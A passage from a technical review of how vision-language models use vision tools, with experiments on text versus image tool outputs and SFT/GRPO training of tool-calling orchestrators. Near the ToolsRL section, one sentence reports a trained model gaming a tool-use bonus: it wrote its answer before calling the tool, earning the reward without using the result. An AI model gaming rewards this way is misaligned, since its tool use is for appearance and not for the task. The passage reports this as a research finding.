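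The text version, with its own worked example, still did better. It raised InternVL3.5-4B to 94.73% and Qwen3-VL-4B to 93.98%, about 30 points above Gemini with the same kind of list. The example probably accounts for this gap, because it showed that the answer is whichever direction most cells contain. In one recorded case, Qwen3-VL-4B counted 93 "left" cells out of 100 and answered correctly. When given a mostly blue flow picture, it used nearly all of its 8,192-token budget reasoning about the colours and then chose the wrong direction.

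The smallest model, InternVL3.5-2B, gained much less from text on some sub-tasks. Its depth score rose only from 29.57% to 32.25%. On visual correspondence, it scored slightly higher with the raw picture (41.86%) than with the list (39.53%). The model still has to find the right entries in the list and compare them.

### Asking GPT-5 Mini to transcribe a depth map

Janjua and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 Mini could do the conversion itself. They gave it instructions and five examples, each an image paired with its Perception Program. They then gave it a new depth map and a list with the depth ranges missing, which it had to fill in.

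They scored each attempt with Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of cells and checks whether both rankings put the same cell nearer:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

A 3-by-3 grid has nine cells, which form 36 pairs. If GPT-5 Mini orders 27 pairs correctly and reverses nine, tau is (27 − 9) / 36 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

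The transcriptions were reasonable on the 3-by-3 grid, but tau fell rapidly towards zero on finer grids. Janjua and colleagues then used the transcriptions as the tool result for HardBLINK questions with five markers. Accuracy stayed at around 50% whatever the grid size. With lists made directly from the depth map, accuracy rose as the grid became finer, and at 16 by 16 it was much higher than with the transcriptions.

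This test is harder than answering a depth question. A 16-by-16 grid has 256 cells and 32,640 pairs, many of them at almost the same depth, so small errors can reverse their order. A model that can't write out all those values could still tell which of two marked points is brighter. The transcription result is good evidence that GPT-5 Mini can't recover fine detail from the map, but it probably understates what the model can get from it.

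A similar test used pairs of images with lines drawn between matching points. GPT-5 Mini received the coordinates of each point in the first image and had to follow the line to find the coordinates of its end in the second. It often copied the first set of coordinates instead. This gives a small error when the camera has barely moved, as in most of these pairs, but the error grows with the distance between the points. When Janjua and colleagues used these transcriptions to answer the benchmark's questions, accuracy was below the 85% reached by the closest-coordinates rule, which ignores the images.

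### Adding structured text to Visual Sketchpad

In these experiments, the VLM never had to request anything. Janjua and colleagues also used structured text in Visual Sketchpad, where GPT-5 Mini decides which tools to call. They converted the output of its depth estimator and object detector to this format and added a tool that returns the coordinates of the marked points.

| Test | Sketchpad (%) | Sketchpad with structured text (%) |
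|---|---|---|
| HardBLINK, three markers | 71.77 | 81.45 |
| HardBLINK, four markers | 62.90 | 83.06 |
| HardBLINK, five markers | 56.45 | 79.84 |
| Object localisation | 67.21 | 80.33 |

The depth average rose from 63.71% to 81.45%, the same as when GPT-5 Mini received the list automatically. Sketchpad usually wrote code to process the list, whereas GPT-5 Mini on its own read it directly.

The paper gives the baseline for localisation as 67.21% in its main results, which the table here uses, but as 60.43% in its comparison with structured text. The 60.43% is probably a copying error. It is identical to Sketchpad's score on semantic correspondence, where 84 correct answers out of 139 give that percentage. Localisation has 122 questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 122 gives 60.43%. The gain on localisation is therefore more likely to be 13 points than 20.

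The new coordinate tool makes the cause of the depth gain uncertain. VipAct's marker detector was essential to its success on BLINK's depth questions, and the coordinate tool could be just as important here. Testing Sketchpad with the coordinate tool and the original depth pictures would have shown how much the text itself added.

Structured text without Sketchpad also uses fewer tokens. Sketchpad used an average of 6,408 to 40,300 tokens per question, depending on the test, while GPT-5 Mini with a Perception Program used 912 to 13,793.

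### Which conditions included the coordinates

The same uncertainty affects the main results. Janjua and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of the marked answer options "as an additional P²", their abbreviation for Perception Program. They describe the no-tool condition as containing only the images and question, and the raw condition as adding the tool output. These descriptions imply that only the text condition included the coordinates, but Janjua and colleagues never state this explicitly.

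If so, the comparison on depth changes two things. With the raw map, GPT-5 Mini has to locate each marker and then judge the shade at the same place on the map, whereas with the text version it can look up the cell that contains each coordinate. Some of the rise from 65.05% to 81.45% may come from having the markers' coordinates.

Coordinates are unlikely to account for all of the gain. On questions with five markers, GPT-5 Mini scored around 50% with its own faulty transcriptions and 74.19% with accurate depth values. If it had the coordinates in both cases, they don't explain that difference. Coordinates could explain much of the gain on visual correspondence, where a rule that uses only coordinates scores 85%. Multi-view reasoning has no marked points, so coordinates can't explain the 41-point gap between raw output and text there.

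### Summaries that nearly contain the answer

Multi-view reasoning has a different weakness because the script does most of the interpretation by averaging the flow and keeping only its horizontal direction. The question is whether the camera moved left or right, and the summary consists of the words "left" and "right" repeated a hundred times, so a one-line program could answer by counting them.

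Semantic correspondence is similar, since a model can choose the option with the highest score. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3-VL-4B both scored 64.03% with the text version, and InternVL3.5-4B scored 62.59%. Such similar scores from very different models suggest that they mostly copied the tool's choice, and that the tool is right about 64% of the time. Gemini scored 74.10%, perhaps because it combined the scores with its own analysis of the images. On the jigsaw, the two versions contain different evidence. The raw version shows each piece pasted into the gap, while the text version gives similarity scores from separate calculations.

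Depth is a fairer test in this respect, because the list doesn't name the nearest marker. But Janjua and colleagues chose the tool for each sub-task in advance, along with a summary suited to its questions. Their results show what a VLM can do when those choices have been made well, and an orchestrator that has to make them itself could do much worse.

*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) examined how much it helps for a text summary to match the answer options, using multiple-choice questions about pictures from a campus robot. Detectors find objects and estimate their distances, a script turns the results into text, and a language model answers without receiving the picture. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, this system scored 78.92%, compared with 74.62% for a VLM of similar size that received the picture. With 3-billion-parameter models, the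 scores were 76.73% and 69.13%.

The script sorts distances into "under 5 m", "5 to 15 m" and "over 15 m", which are also the answer options. Xu and Sankar reworded every question and option to check whether the system was only matching phrases. The lead remained, at 7.4 points for the larger models and 4.1 for the smaller ones. They then replaced the distance bands with plain figures in metres, which removed 3.5 points of the larger model's original 4.3-point lead and 5.4 of the smaller one's 7.6, so most of the benefit came from sorting the distances in advance. In an earlier version of the system, the language model could receive a distance of 4.2 metres and still choose the wrong band.

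The VLM also scored 12.4 points lower when Xu and Sankar drew each object's name and distance onto the image than when they gave it the same facts as text. The advantage of text over the plain image may depend on training, though, because the detectors had been trained on other recordings from the same campus and the VLM had not. After Xu and Sankar trained a VLM and a text-only model on the same 16,000 examples, the two scored about the same, at 84.41% and 83.96%.

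### Returning pictures and text when the model chooses its tools

In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared returning tool results as pictures and as text in a system where the VLM chooses its own tools. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, without further training, four tools for locating objects, outlining them, measuring depth, and estimating orientation or camera motion. Their benchmark has 516 six-option questions, most of which require several tools in sequence, for example to find the farthest of several teddy bears.

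| Form of result | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No tools | 35.3 |
| Pictures only | 45.9 |
| Text only | 66.5 |
| Text and pictures | 66.0 |

Text outperformed pictures by 20 points, so Janjua and colleagues' result doesn't depend entirely on choosing the tool in advance. Adding pictures to the text made almost no difference.

Only the results of the locating and outlining tools changed form in this experiment. The depth tool always took the coordinates of a point and returned a distance in metres. The model could copy coordinates from the locating tool's text results into its depth request, but had to estimate them by eye when the results were pictures. Text may therefore have helped partly because the model could pass it accurately to the next tool. The questions also favour tools, since the researchers used results from specialised vision models to write and filter them.

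Text can also be worse than images. *TAMA* (2025) tests an agent for understanding step-by-step activities with tools that return either images or captions of those images. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B all did better with images, and only MiMo-VL-7B did better with captions. The same VLM that ran the agent wrote the captions, so they could contain only information that model had already extracted from the images. A Perception Program, by contrast, contains measurements from a separate expert, which the VLM might not be able to make itself.

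An orchestrator can receive both pictures and text, as in OpenVLHarness. Zhou and colleagues first gave Qwen3-VL-8B raw access to the tools, which raised its average score by 3.8 points. They then turned the results into labelled pictures with short descriptions and gave the model full instructions for each tool, which together added another 3.4 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. On general questions about images, raw tools lowered the score from 58.0 to 52.4, and the two changes brought it back only to 56.1.

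They also had another model, Kimi K3, diagnose 9,893 failures of the complete system. It attributed only 3 to 8% of them, depending on the type of task, mainly to the orchestrator ignoring correct results or being unable to use them. Once results are in a readable form, most remaining failures seem to have other causes.

### Correct evidence and a wrong answer

Even so, a model can get a clear result and still answer against it, as Wang and Wang found with their illusion agent. Their test mixed classic illusions with altered copies. In the Hering illusion, for example, straight lines look bent because of the pattern behind them, while the altered copy has the same pattern but lines that really are bent. Without tools, the models they tested were almost always right about genuine illusions and did well below chance on altered ones. The models seemed to recognise the illusion and give its usual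 answer. The agent often did the same, even after drawing a correct reference line that showed that the line in the picture was curved.

This finding is qualitative, and some runs used a different version of Gemini Flash because access was limited. The finding shows that this kind of failure occurs, but not how common it is or whether it also occurs in other models.

It also leaves open whether a text result, such as "the line bends by 12 pixels at its centre", would have changed the answer. The competition's rules for these yes-or-no questions barred systems that decide by measurement, so the agent had to compare the lines by eye.

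Wang and Wang's second example does involve text. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, a colour tool returned codes such as #8F8F8F and #909090 for two patches. The agent noted the difference but called the colours "effectively the same", which favoured the usual illusion answer. This is weaker evidence of a reasoning mistake, because the two greys are only one step apart on a 256-level scale, and Wang and Wang found that image compression can shift identical colours by several steps. To interpret the codes correctly, the agent would need to know how large a difference compression alone can produce, which the tool doesn't report.

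## Training experiments: learning which expert to call and when

Small open models often don't request tool results when acting as orchestrators, so even clear results can't help them. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several VLMs 18 tools for reading maps, finding small objects and tracing routes. GPT-5 improved with the tools, but the open Qwen3-VL models often did worse than without them.

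Li and colleagues then examined 300 questions that GPT-5 had answered correctly with the tools. Qwen3-VL-8B got 166 of them wrong. In 59% of these errors it skipped a tool it needed, and in 31% a tool result misled it. Badly formatted calls caused only 2%. The largest Qwen3-VL model made 133 errors, and tool results misled it in 61% of them. Choosing questions that GPT-5 got right exaggerates its lead, but the breakdown suggests that the smaller models mostly need to learn when to call a tool.

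Researchers usually teach an orchestrator which expert to call and when in two stages. The orchestrator first imitates example trajectories, then practises by reinforcement learning. This training doesn't change the vision experts.

### Imitating example trajectories

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on trajectories from a stronger model, called the teacher. For VisHarness, Fan and colleagues started with 4,499 images, each with a request to outline or count something. Kimi-K2.5, a large open VLM, attempted each request with the real tools and without access to the correct answer. A second large model retried the failures. The researchers kept a trajectory only if its mask overlapped the correct one by at least 70%, or if its count was within 30% of the true number. This left 3,033 trajectories, which they split into 13,323 single turns.

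For each turn, the student model (Qwen3-VL-8B) receives the context up to that point, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's next response more probable. The quantity to minimise is

loss = −Σₖ log π(token *k* | context, earlier tokens of the response)

The sum covers only the teacher's responses and leaves out the tool results, because the model receives those as input and never has to generate them.

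The filter favours requests the teacher could handle. It kept 86% of the trajectories for ReasonSeg, where the model outlines an object from an indirect description, but only 60% of those for counting. The student therefore gets fewer examples of the hardest counting scenes. The second stage uses all 4,499 requests.

### Rewarding the better runs

The second stage usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same question several times, a program scores each run, and training makes the responses in above-average runs more probable. VisHarness's reward for outlining objects is

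reward = 8 × overlap − 3

A mask overlap of 0.9 therefore earns 8 × 0.9 − 3 = 4.2. GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

VisHarness makes eight runs per question, but this example uses four to show the calculation. The four rewards have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2.83.

| Run | Overlap | Reward | Advantage |
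|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.28 |
| D | 0 | −3.0 | −1.70 |

Run D may have outlined the object perfectly and then failed to submit the result. GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage, so D's good early calls become less probable along with its bad ending. Over many runs, this effect is usually offset because the same good calls also appear in successful runs. GRPO also limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities.

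The 8 and the 3 in the reward have almost no effect on training. Multiplying every reward by 8 also multiplies the standard deviation by 8, and subtracting 3 lowers the mean by 3, so the advantages stay the same. The advantages depend on how the runs in a group differ. If all the runs fail in the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is the main reason for starting with SFT, which makes at least some successful runs likely. VisHarness also discards any group whose rewards are nearly equal and draws another question.

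For counting, the reward is

reward = max(−3, 5 − 8 × |predicted count − true count| / true count)

A count of 45 when the true number is 50 scores 4.2. The formula doesn't include position, so 50 boxes around the wrong objects would score the maximum of 5.

SFT took about 2.7 hours on eight GPUs. Reinforcement learning took about 90 hours and needed four more GPUs to run the vision experts.

### VisHarness before and after training

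The table compares versions of VisHarness on ReasonSeg, described above, and two other tests. Dense200 requires drawing boxes around many small objects, and none of its images appeared in training. gRefCOCO requires outlining all the objects that match a phrase, if any do. The Dense200 score reflects both missed and false boxes, while the ReasonSeg and gRefCOCO scores average several measures of mask overlap.

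| Version | Dense200 | ReasonSeg | gRefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without experts | 11.44 | n/a | n/a |
| Untrained, with experts | 8.4 | 3.6 | 26.32 |
| SFT only | 68.7 | 69.0 | 60.93 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.0 | 67.1 | 61.88 |
| Both stages | 67.5 | 70.2 | 63.97 |

Adding experts to the untrained model lowered its Dense200 score, while the fully trained agent scored 67.5. Much of the untrained model's failure comes from omitting MergeBoxMask, the call that submits the result, so the rise from 3.6 to 69.0 on ReasonSeg may come more from learning to submit than from learning to choose experts. A fairer baseline would automatically submit the untrained model's latest result.

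The trained versions are easier to compare with one another. Adding reinforcement learning to SFT gained three points on gRefCOCO and about one on ReasonSeg, but lost about one on Dense200. Fan and colleagues suggest that the counting reward caused the loss, since it doesn't depend on where the boxes are. On REC-8K, a counting test, the average error fell from 16.73 objects to 10.34 after SFT and 8.91 after both stages. The final error was lower than the 10.04 of Molmo2-4B, the model behind VisHarness's pointing tool, so combining experts worked better than relying on that one.

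VisHarness trained on 0.76% of gRefCOCO's training data and came within two points of GSVA, a specialised model trained on all of it. That percentage excludes the much larger amounts of data used to train VisHarness's experts. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of tools, which would require a model trained on the same tasks without tools.

### Tool training against ordinary training

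Song and colleagues made that comparison for AdaReasoner in January 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately on each type of task, with tools and without them ("direct" in the table). VSP is a planning test about crossing a frozen lake, drawn as a grid with holes in the ice. GUIChat has questions about screenshots of web pages, and the WebMMU questions used here are about what action to take on a page.

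| Training | VSP (%) | BLINK jigsaw (%) | GUIChat (%) | WebMMU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.09 | 52.67 | 59.46 | 67.48 |
| Direct SFT | 46.64 | 88.00 | 62.68 | 65.65 |
| Direct GRPO | 30.18 | 80.00 | 67.67 | 83.54 |
| Tool SFT only | 64.91 | 83.33 | 61.85 | 64.63 |
| Tool GRPO only | 73.18 | 80.67 | 92.52 | 88.62 |
| Tool SFT, then tool GRPO | 97.64 | 96.00 | 88.57 | 82.32 |

On the jigsaw task, the full recipe scored 43 points higher than the untrained model but only eight points higher than direct SFT, so most of the improvement was available without tools. The eight-point difference is 12 of the 150 puzzles, a little more than chance would easily explain.

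On WebMMU, the full recipe scored slightly below direct GRPO. Tools still helped, since GRPO with tools and no SFT scored 88.62%, the highest WebMMU score in the table. Song and colleagues suggest that their example trajectories, which crop part of a page and then read its text, made the model less likely to find better strategies. Starting with SFT worked much better on the planning and jigsaw tasks, which have a clear best procedure to imitate.

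Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in June 2026 with PERIA, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B that answers spatial questions. Its example trajectories came from GPT-5. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks similar to those in PERIA's training data and on seven others.

| Version | Familiar benchmarks (%) | New benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without tools | 44.1 | 31.7 |
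| Trained and tested without tools | 40.9 | 34.7 |
| Tool SFT only | 46.9 | 34.7 |
| Tool reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 26.9 |
| Both stages | 54.1 | 36.1 |

Training without tools lowered accuracy on the familiar benchmarks, mainly because the model became worse at finding small details. That drop accounts for part of PERIA's 13-point lead over this version, so its 10-point lead over the untrained model is a safer estimate of the gain.

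Li and colleagues also took tools away from the finished agent. With none, its average on the familiar benchmarks fell to 44.4%, almost the untrained score. The exception was ReasonMap, which asks for routes on transit maps. The trained agent scored 27.1% there with tools and 26.6% without them, compared with 12.3% before training, so training had improved the model's own ability and the tools added almost nothing at test time.

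Removing only the perception tools, the vision experts that find text, objects and outlines, lowered PERIA's average to 43.5%. Removing only the interaction tools, which crop images and draw on them, lowered it to 47.4%. The vision experts therefore seem to matter more. Both drops probably overstate the tools' value, though, because PERIA had learned to rely on them.

### How much of the planning gain belongs to the path-finding tool

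AdaReasoner's best planning result depends on A\*, a standard algorithm that isn't a vision model. The orchestrator gives A\* the coordinates of a start, a goal and any obstacles, and if they are correct, A\* computes the shortest safe route.

VSP has two kinds of question. Navigation questions ask for a safe route across the lake, and verification questions ask whether a given route is safe. A\* is relevant only to navigation questions.

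| Training and tools | Navigation (%) | Verification (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SFT, no tools | 42.67 | 51.40 | 46.64 |
| Tool training without A\* | 44.83 | 94.20 | 67.27 |
| Tool training without A\*, with examples of correcting mistakes | 84.33 | 99.80 | 91.36 |
| Tool training with A\* | 96.33 | 99.20 | 97.64 |

The full system scores 51 points higher than direct SFT overall. Without A\*, the lead is about 21 points, so A\* accounts for about 30 points of the gain. On navigation, A\* accounts for nearly all of the gain, because the version without it barely beats direct SFT.

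But the model can also learn to navigate without A\*. When Song and colleagues added training examples in which the model notices a bad route and backtracks, navigation accuracy reached 84.33%. A\* and self-correction can partly substitute for each other, so the measured benefit of A\* depends on whether the comparison model was trained to correct itself.

The verification questions give better evidence that visual tools help. The agent uses one tool to locate the starting point and another to draw the proposed route on the map, then checks whether the line crosses a hole. Tool training without A\* scored 94.20% on these questions, while direct SFT scored 51.40%, about the same as guessing.

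Larger models can use this help without training. When Song and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B coordinates from the pointing tool, its verification accuracy rose from 53.12% to 87.87%. Drawing the route on the picture raised it only to 61.31%, another case in which text was more useful than an image. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only seven percentage points from either form.

### Training only the choice of tool

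Another option is to train a separate selector and leave the answering model unchanged. *Learning to Select Visual Tools from Experience* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, CVPR 2026) does this with a system called VisTA. The selector, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the image, the question and a numbered list of 23 tools. The list gives only broad categories, such as chart analysis, so the selector has to learn by trial which tools work. A frozen VLM then answers using the chosen tools' results.

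The reward depends on whether the frozen model answers correctly with and without the tools:

| Without tools | With tools | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

The penalty for harmful tools has less effect than it appears to. The frozen model's tool-free answer to a given question should be the same for the whole group, so the rewards in that group are either 1 and 0 or 1 and −0.5. If two runs succeed and two fail, GRPO turns either set of rewards into advantages of 1 and −1. Unless the tool-free answer varies, the reward is equivalent to rewarding only right answers. It also doesn't discourage calls to tools that are unnecessary but harmless.

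With another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the frozen model, the trained selector raised accuracy on ChartQA from 76.4% without tools to 79.1%, or to 79.9% if it could revise its choice twice. An untrained selector scored 76.1%. The gain was larger on altered charts, some with their labels removed, where accuracy rose from 62.3% to 75.8%. The answering model reached only 64.3% on those charts when it was trained with GRPO and had no tools.

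Huang and colleagues also tested using the same chart tool for every question. The best tool scored 78.3% on ordinary ChartQA, less than a point below the selector's 79.1%. During training, the selector's preferences came to match the tools' individual accuracies, with a correlation above 0.8. It seems mainly to have learned which tools are good in general. Choosing the best single tool for each question would have scored 88.0%, so there was much more to gain from matching tools to questions.

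VisTA chooses tools but doesn't write their inputs. It can select a chart reader that processes the whole image, but it can't specify where a cropping tool should crop. An orchestrator that needs the depth at two particular points would also have to learn to provide their coordinates.

### Whether to reward good tool calls

A reward for the final answer says nothing about which calls were useful, so several researchers reward the calls directly. AdaReasoner's reward is

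total = format × (*w*₁ × tool score + *w*₂ × answer score)

The format term is 1 if every turn is correctly formatted and 0 otherwise, so one malformed turn makes the whole reward 0. The tool score is the average score of the calls, each scored from 0 to 4. A call earns one point for its structure, one for naming a real tool, and up to one each for the names and the values of its inputs. A call with two input values scores 3.5 if its only error is one wrong value. A run with a correct answer gets full reward even if it used no tools, while a run with a wrong answer can still earn some reward for good calls.

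Song and colleagues tested different reward weights in 100 steps of training on VSP. Accuracy was 71.45% with no tool reward and 93.27% when the tool score had twice the weight of the answer score. The tool reward clearly sped up learning, though longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, found that the timing of rewards also matters. Their method, ToolsRL, uses no example trajectories. It rewards only accurate tool use in the first stage and only correct answers in the second. The tools are zooming, rotating, flipping and drawing, for which the right action is easy to know in advance. For example, if the researchers turn a page upside down, the correct call turns it back.

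For zooming, the reward compares the cropped area with the target:

reward = 2TP / (2TP + 0.1FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of target pixels inside the crop, FP the number of other pixels inside it, and FN the number of target pixels left out. Suppose the target covers 100 pixels. A loose crop of 400 pixels that contains the whole target scores 200 / (200 + 30) = 0.87. A tight crop that contains only half the target scores 100 / (100 + 50) = 0.67. The score penalizes missing target pixels more than extra background because the missing part may contain the answer, while extra background does little harm.

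The table compares this method with other rewards, all using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first column gives results on documents that are often rotated or flipped, and the second on infographics at reduced resolution.

| Reward | Rotated documents | Small infographics | ChartQA-Pro | TableVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 50.9 | 31.7 | 66.2 |
| Answers only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 37.6 | 70.6 |
| Answers, with a bonus for using tools | 71.1 | 62.5 | 35.2 | 68.3 |
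| Answers and accurate calls together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 35.9 | 70.5 |
| Accurate calls first, then answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 38.8 | 70.2 |

Rewarding accurate calls and answers at the same time did worse than rewarding answers alone, while rewarding them in successive stages did best on three of the four tests. The advantage of training in stages was large when the image needed correcting and negligible on ordinary charts and tables. Each stage lasted 200 steps, so longer training could explain part of the difference if the single-stage versions had only 200 steps in total.

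Dong and colleagues found that the simple bonus often led the model to write its answer before calling a tool, which earned the bonus without using the tool's result.

PERIA addresses a different weakness of GRPO, which is that every step in a run gets the same advantage. Its training method adds a second advantage for each step by comparing steps that led to the same or nearly the same tool result. For example, if two runs read the same station name from a map but reach different answers, the comparison affects the advantages of the steps that read the name. Exact matching found usable comparisons in 9.3% of runs, because tools often word equivalent results slightly differently. Accepting results that were at least 90% similar raised this to 62.3%.

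Average accuracy was modestly higher with this method (54.1%) than with ordinary GRPO (51.7%). Lowering the threshold to 50% produced more comparisons but cut accuracy to 48.9%, presumably because it grouped steps that had little in common.

### Choosing the questions instead of the reward

Cui, Long and colleagues (November 2026) argue in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should stop rewarding tool calls and choose better training questions instead. On many questions, a model succeeds in some runs and fails in others because its reasoning varies, whether or not it calls a tool. If the successful runs happen to include a call, training reinforces the call anyway. They also warn that rewarding calls according to their estimated benefit can push a model towards calling tools almost always or almost never.

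Their method, AOVO, tests whether an observation makes a difference. It takes a partial run and generates four continuations without a tool result and four with the result from each available expert. Suppose a question about small print comes out right in one of four continuations without OCR and in three of four with it. The success rate rises by 0.5, which is enough for AOVO to label the question "repairable". The other labels are:

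- "harmful", if no expert helps and the result from the model's chosen expert lowers success by at least 0.5;
- "saturated", if at least three of the four continuations succeed in every condition;
- "hard", if at most one of the four succeeds in every condition;
- "reasoning-dominated", for everything else.

Training leaves out the saturated questions. At the start, half of the questions are repairable and a quarter are harmful, so the model also learns when not to call an expert. Only correct answers earn a reward.

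Every 100 steps, AOVO estimates how much tool results now matter in each category:

priority = *c* × benefit + (1 − *c*) × missed benefit + *c* × harm

Here *c* is the share of questions on which the model calls an expert. If the model calls an expert on 60% of a category's questions and gains 10 percentage points on those, but would gain 30 points by calling one on the other 40%, the category's priority is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. Categories with higher priority supply more of the training questions. This adds less than 4% to the computation spent on generating runs.

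Four continuations are a small sample. If a model has an even chance of success with or without a tool, its measured success rate will still be at least 0.5 higher with the tool about 14% of the time. Cui and colleagues tested for such errors by repeating the procedure with no real observations, and only 2.3% of questions received a false "repairable" or "harmful" label. That average is kept low by questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Mislabelling is more likely for questions whose outcome is uncertain, which are the most important for AOVO to sort correctly.

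Cui and colleagues report consistent improvements over other tool-using models across 13 benchmarks. VisTA also fits their argument, since it learns useful preferences from a reward that reduces to correct answers. The AdaReasoner and ToolsRL experiments are harder to reconcile with a general argument against tool rewards, because rewarding good calls helped considerably in both, at least on tasks where a program could identify a good call. Like a tool reward, AOVO relies largely on whether a call helped, but it uses this information to select questions. It is therefore an alternative when nobody can specify the correct call in advance.

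### New tools and new tasks

Training is more valuable if it carries over to tools and tasks the model wasn't trained on, but what counts as "new" differs considerably between tests. In the table, the "before" score is for an untrained system without tools, except in the A\* row, where it is for a trained system without A\*.

| System | What was new at test time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
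| VisHarness | Detection task and images (Dense200) | 11.44 | 67.5 |
| VisTA | Altered charts | 62.3 | 75.8 |
| VisTA | Altered charts, with GPT-4o as the answering model | 50.1 | 75.6 |
| PERIA | Seven benchmarks | 31.7 | 36.1 |
| AdaReasoner | Tool names and descriptions (VSP) | 28.09 | 78.91 |
| AdaReasoner | A\*, added only at test time (VSP) | 67.27 | 70.36 |

The biggest gains came where familiar tools suited the new material. VisHarness was not trained on detection, but it had learned to split crowded images and locate objects in them, and Dense200 requires similar skills. VisTA's selector improved GPT-4o's results without retraining, but prompting GPT-4o to choose the tools itself achieved most of the same gain, with a score of 73.3%. PERIA's new benchmarks include paper folding and tracking a ball, for which its tools are less suitable. On these benchmarks, PERIA scored only 1.4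 points higher than the version trained without tools.

AdaReasoner tests whether a model uses tool descriptions or only memorises tool names. During training, Song and colleagues replaced the names of tools and inputs with random strings and had another model reword the descriptions. The example trajectories came only from the jigsaw task. With ordinary names in both training stages, the model scored 28.00% on VSP, no better than before training. It scored 47.27% with random names in supervised fine-tuning and 78.91% with random names in both stages.

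This is good evidence that the model learned to use the descriptions. It is weaker evidence about new tasks, because the model practised on VSP questions during reinforcement learning, though not during SFT. The tools also did the same jobs under their new names.

When Song and colleagues added A\* only at test time, 94.5% of the model's calls to it worked, and navigation accuracy rose from 44.83% to 62.33%. But the model also called A\* on verification questions, where it didn't help, and accuracy there fell from 94.20% to 80.00%. In the version that had learned to correct its own mistakes, only 16.9% of A\* calls worked, and navigation accuracy fell from 84.33% to 55.17%. After practicing with A\* during reinforcement learning, the model used it regularly for navigation and almost stopped calling it for verification.

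Other trained agents are sensitive to smaller changes. DeepEyes, which learned to zoom by reinforcement learning, scored 90.10% on V\*Bench in its original set-up but 67.54% when Song and colleagues changed the tool definitions and the order of the image and question. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B also scored lower in Song and colleagues' set-up (63.35%) than in Dong and colleagues' evaluation (75.9%).

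## Causal studies: how much of the gain comes from the tool results

An orchestrator can score higher with tools even if its answers don't depend on what the tools return. Training may have improved the model's own perception, as it did for PERIA on transit maps, or a longer prompt may have helped. Writing the request might also help, whatever image comes back, because to request a crop the model has to write down what it is looking for and where.

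The two main causal studies tested only crop-and-zoom, so their results may not apply to vision expert models such as detectors and depth estimators.

### Questions fixed and questions broken

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026, ICML) splits the effect of tools into four parts. The same model answers every question twice, once without tools and once with a prompt that offers them. Calling a tool can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Either change can also happen without a call, because the tool description in the prompt may affect the answer.

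Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With tools, some of its answers change:

| Change | After a call | Without a call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Right answers broken | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The net gain is (6 + 1) − (4 + 1) = 2, so accuracy rises from 60% to 62%. If training cut the number of broken answers from five to two, the net gain would rise to 5 points, although the tools would fix no more answers than before.

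Each of the four numbers is the product of three proportions. If the model calls the tool on 30 of the 40 questions it gets wrong on its own, and 6 of those come out right, then

answers fixed after a call = 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.06

The three proportions are the share of questions the model can't answer alone, the share of those questions on which it calls the tool, and the share of those calls that end in a right answer. A fall in the number of fixed answers could therefore mean that the model is using the tool less well or that it has fewer mistakes left to fix.

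These counts don't prove that the crop fixed the answer. Ma and colleagues checked 269 answers that became right after a call. Two PhD students and Gemini 3 Pro each judged whether the crop had helped in a way that would make sense to a person. All three agreed that the crop had helped in this way in 93% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, but in only 63% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### What training with a zoom tool changes

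Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had learned to use the crop-and-zoom tool before its release. They tested each model at 21 points during training, with and without the tool, on six sets of questions about small details in large images.

At each point, they divided the improvement since the start into two parts:

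change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the gap between them

They then added up the size of each part over all of training. The gap's share of the total, called the "tool contribution ratio", was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL-8B, so most of the change was in the models' ability to answer without tools.

The ratio ignores whether a change is positive or negative, so it is easy to misread. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it available, so the advantage of having the tool shrank. Its ratio of 0.22 measures that loss, not the tool's share of the gain. The ratio also describes only what training changed. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it, apparently before this training began, so the tool was already useful.

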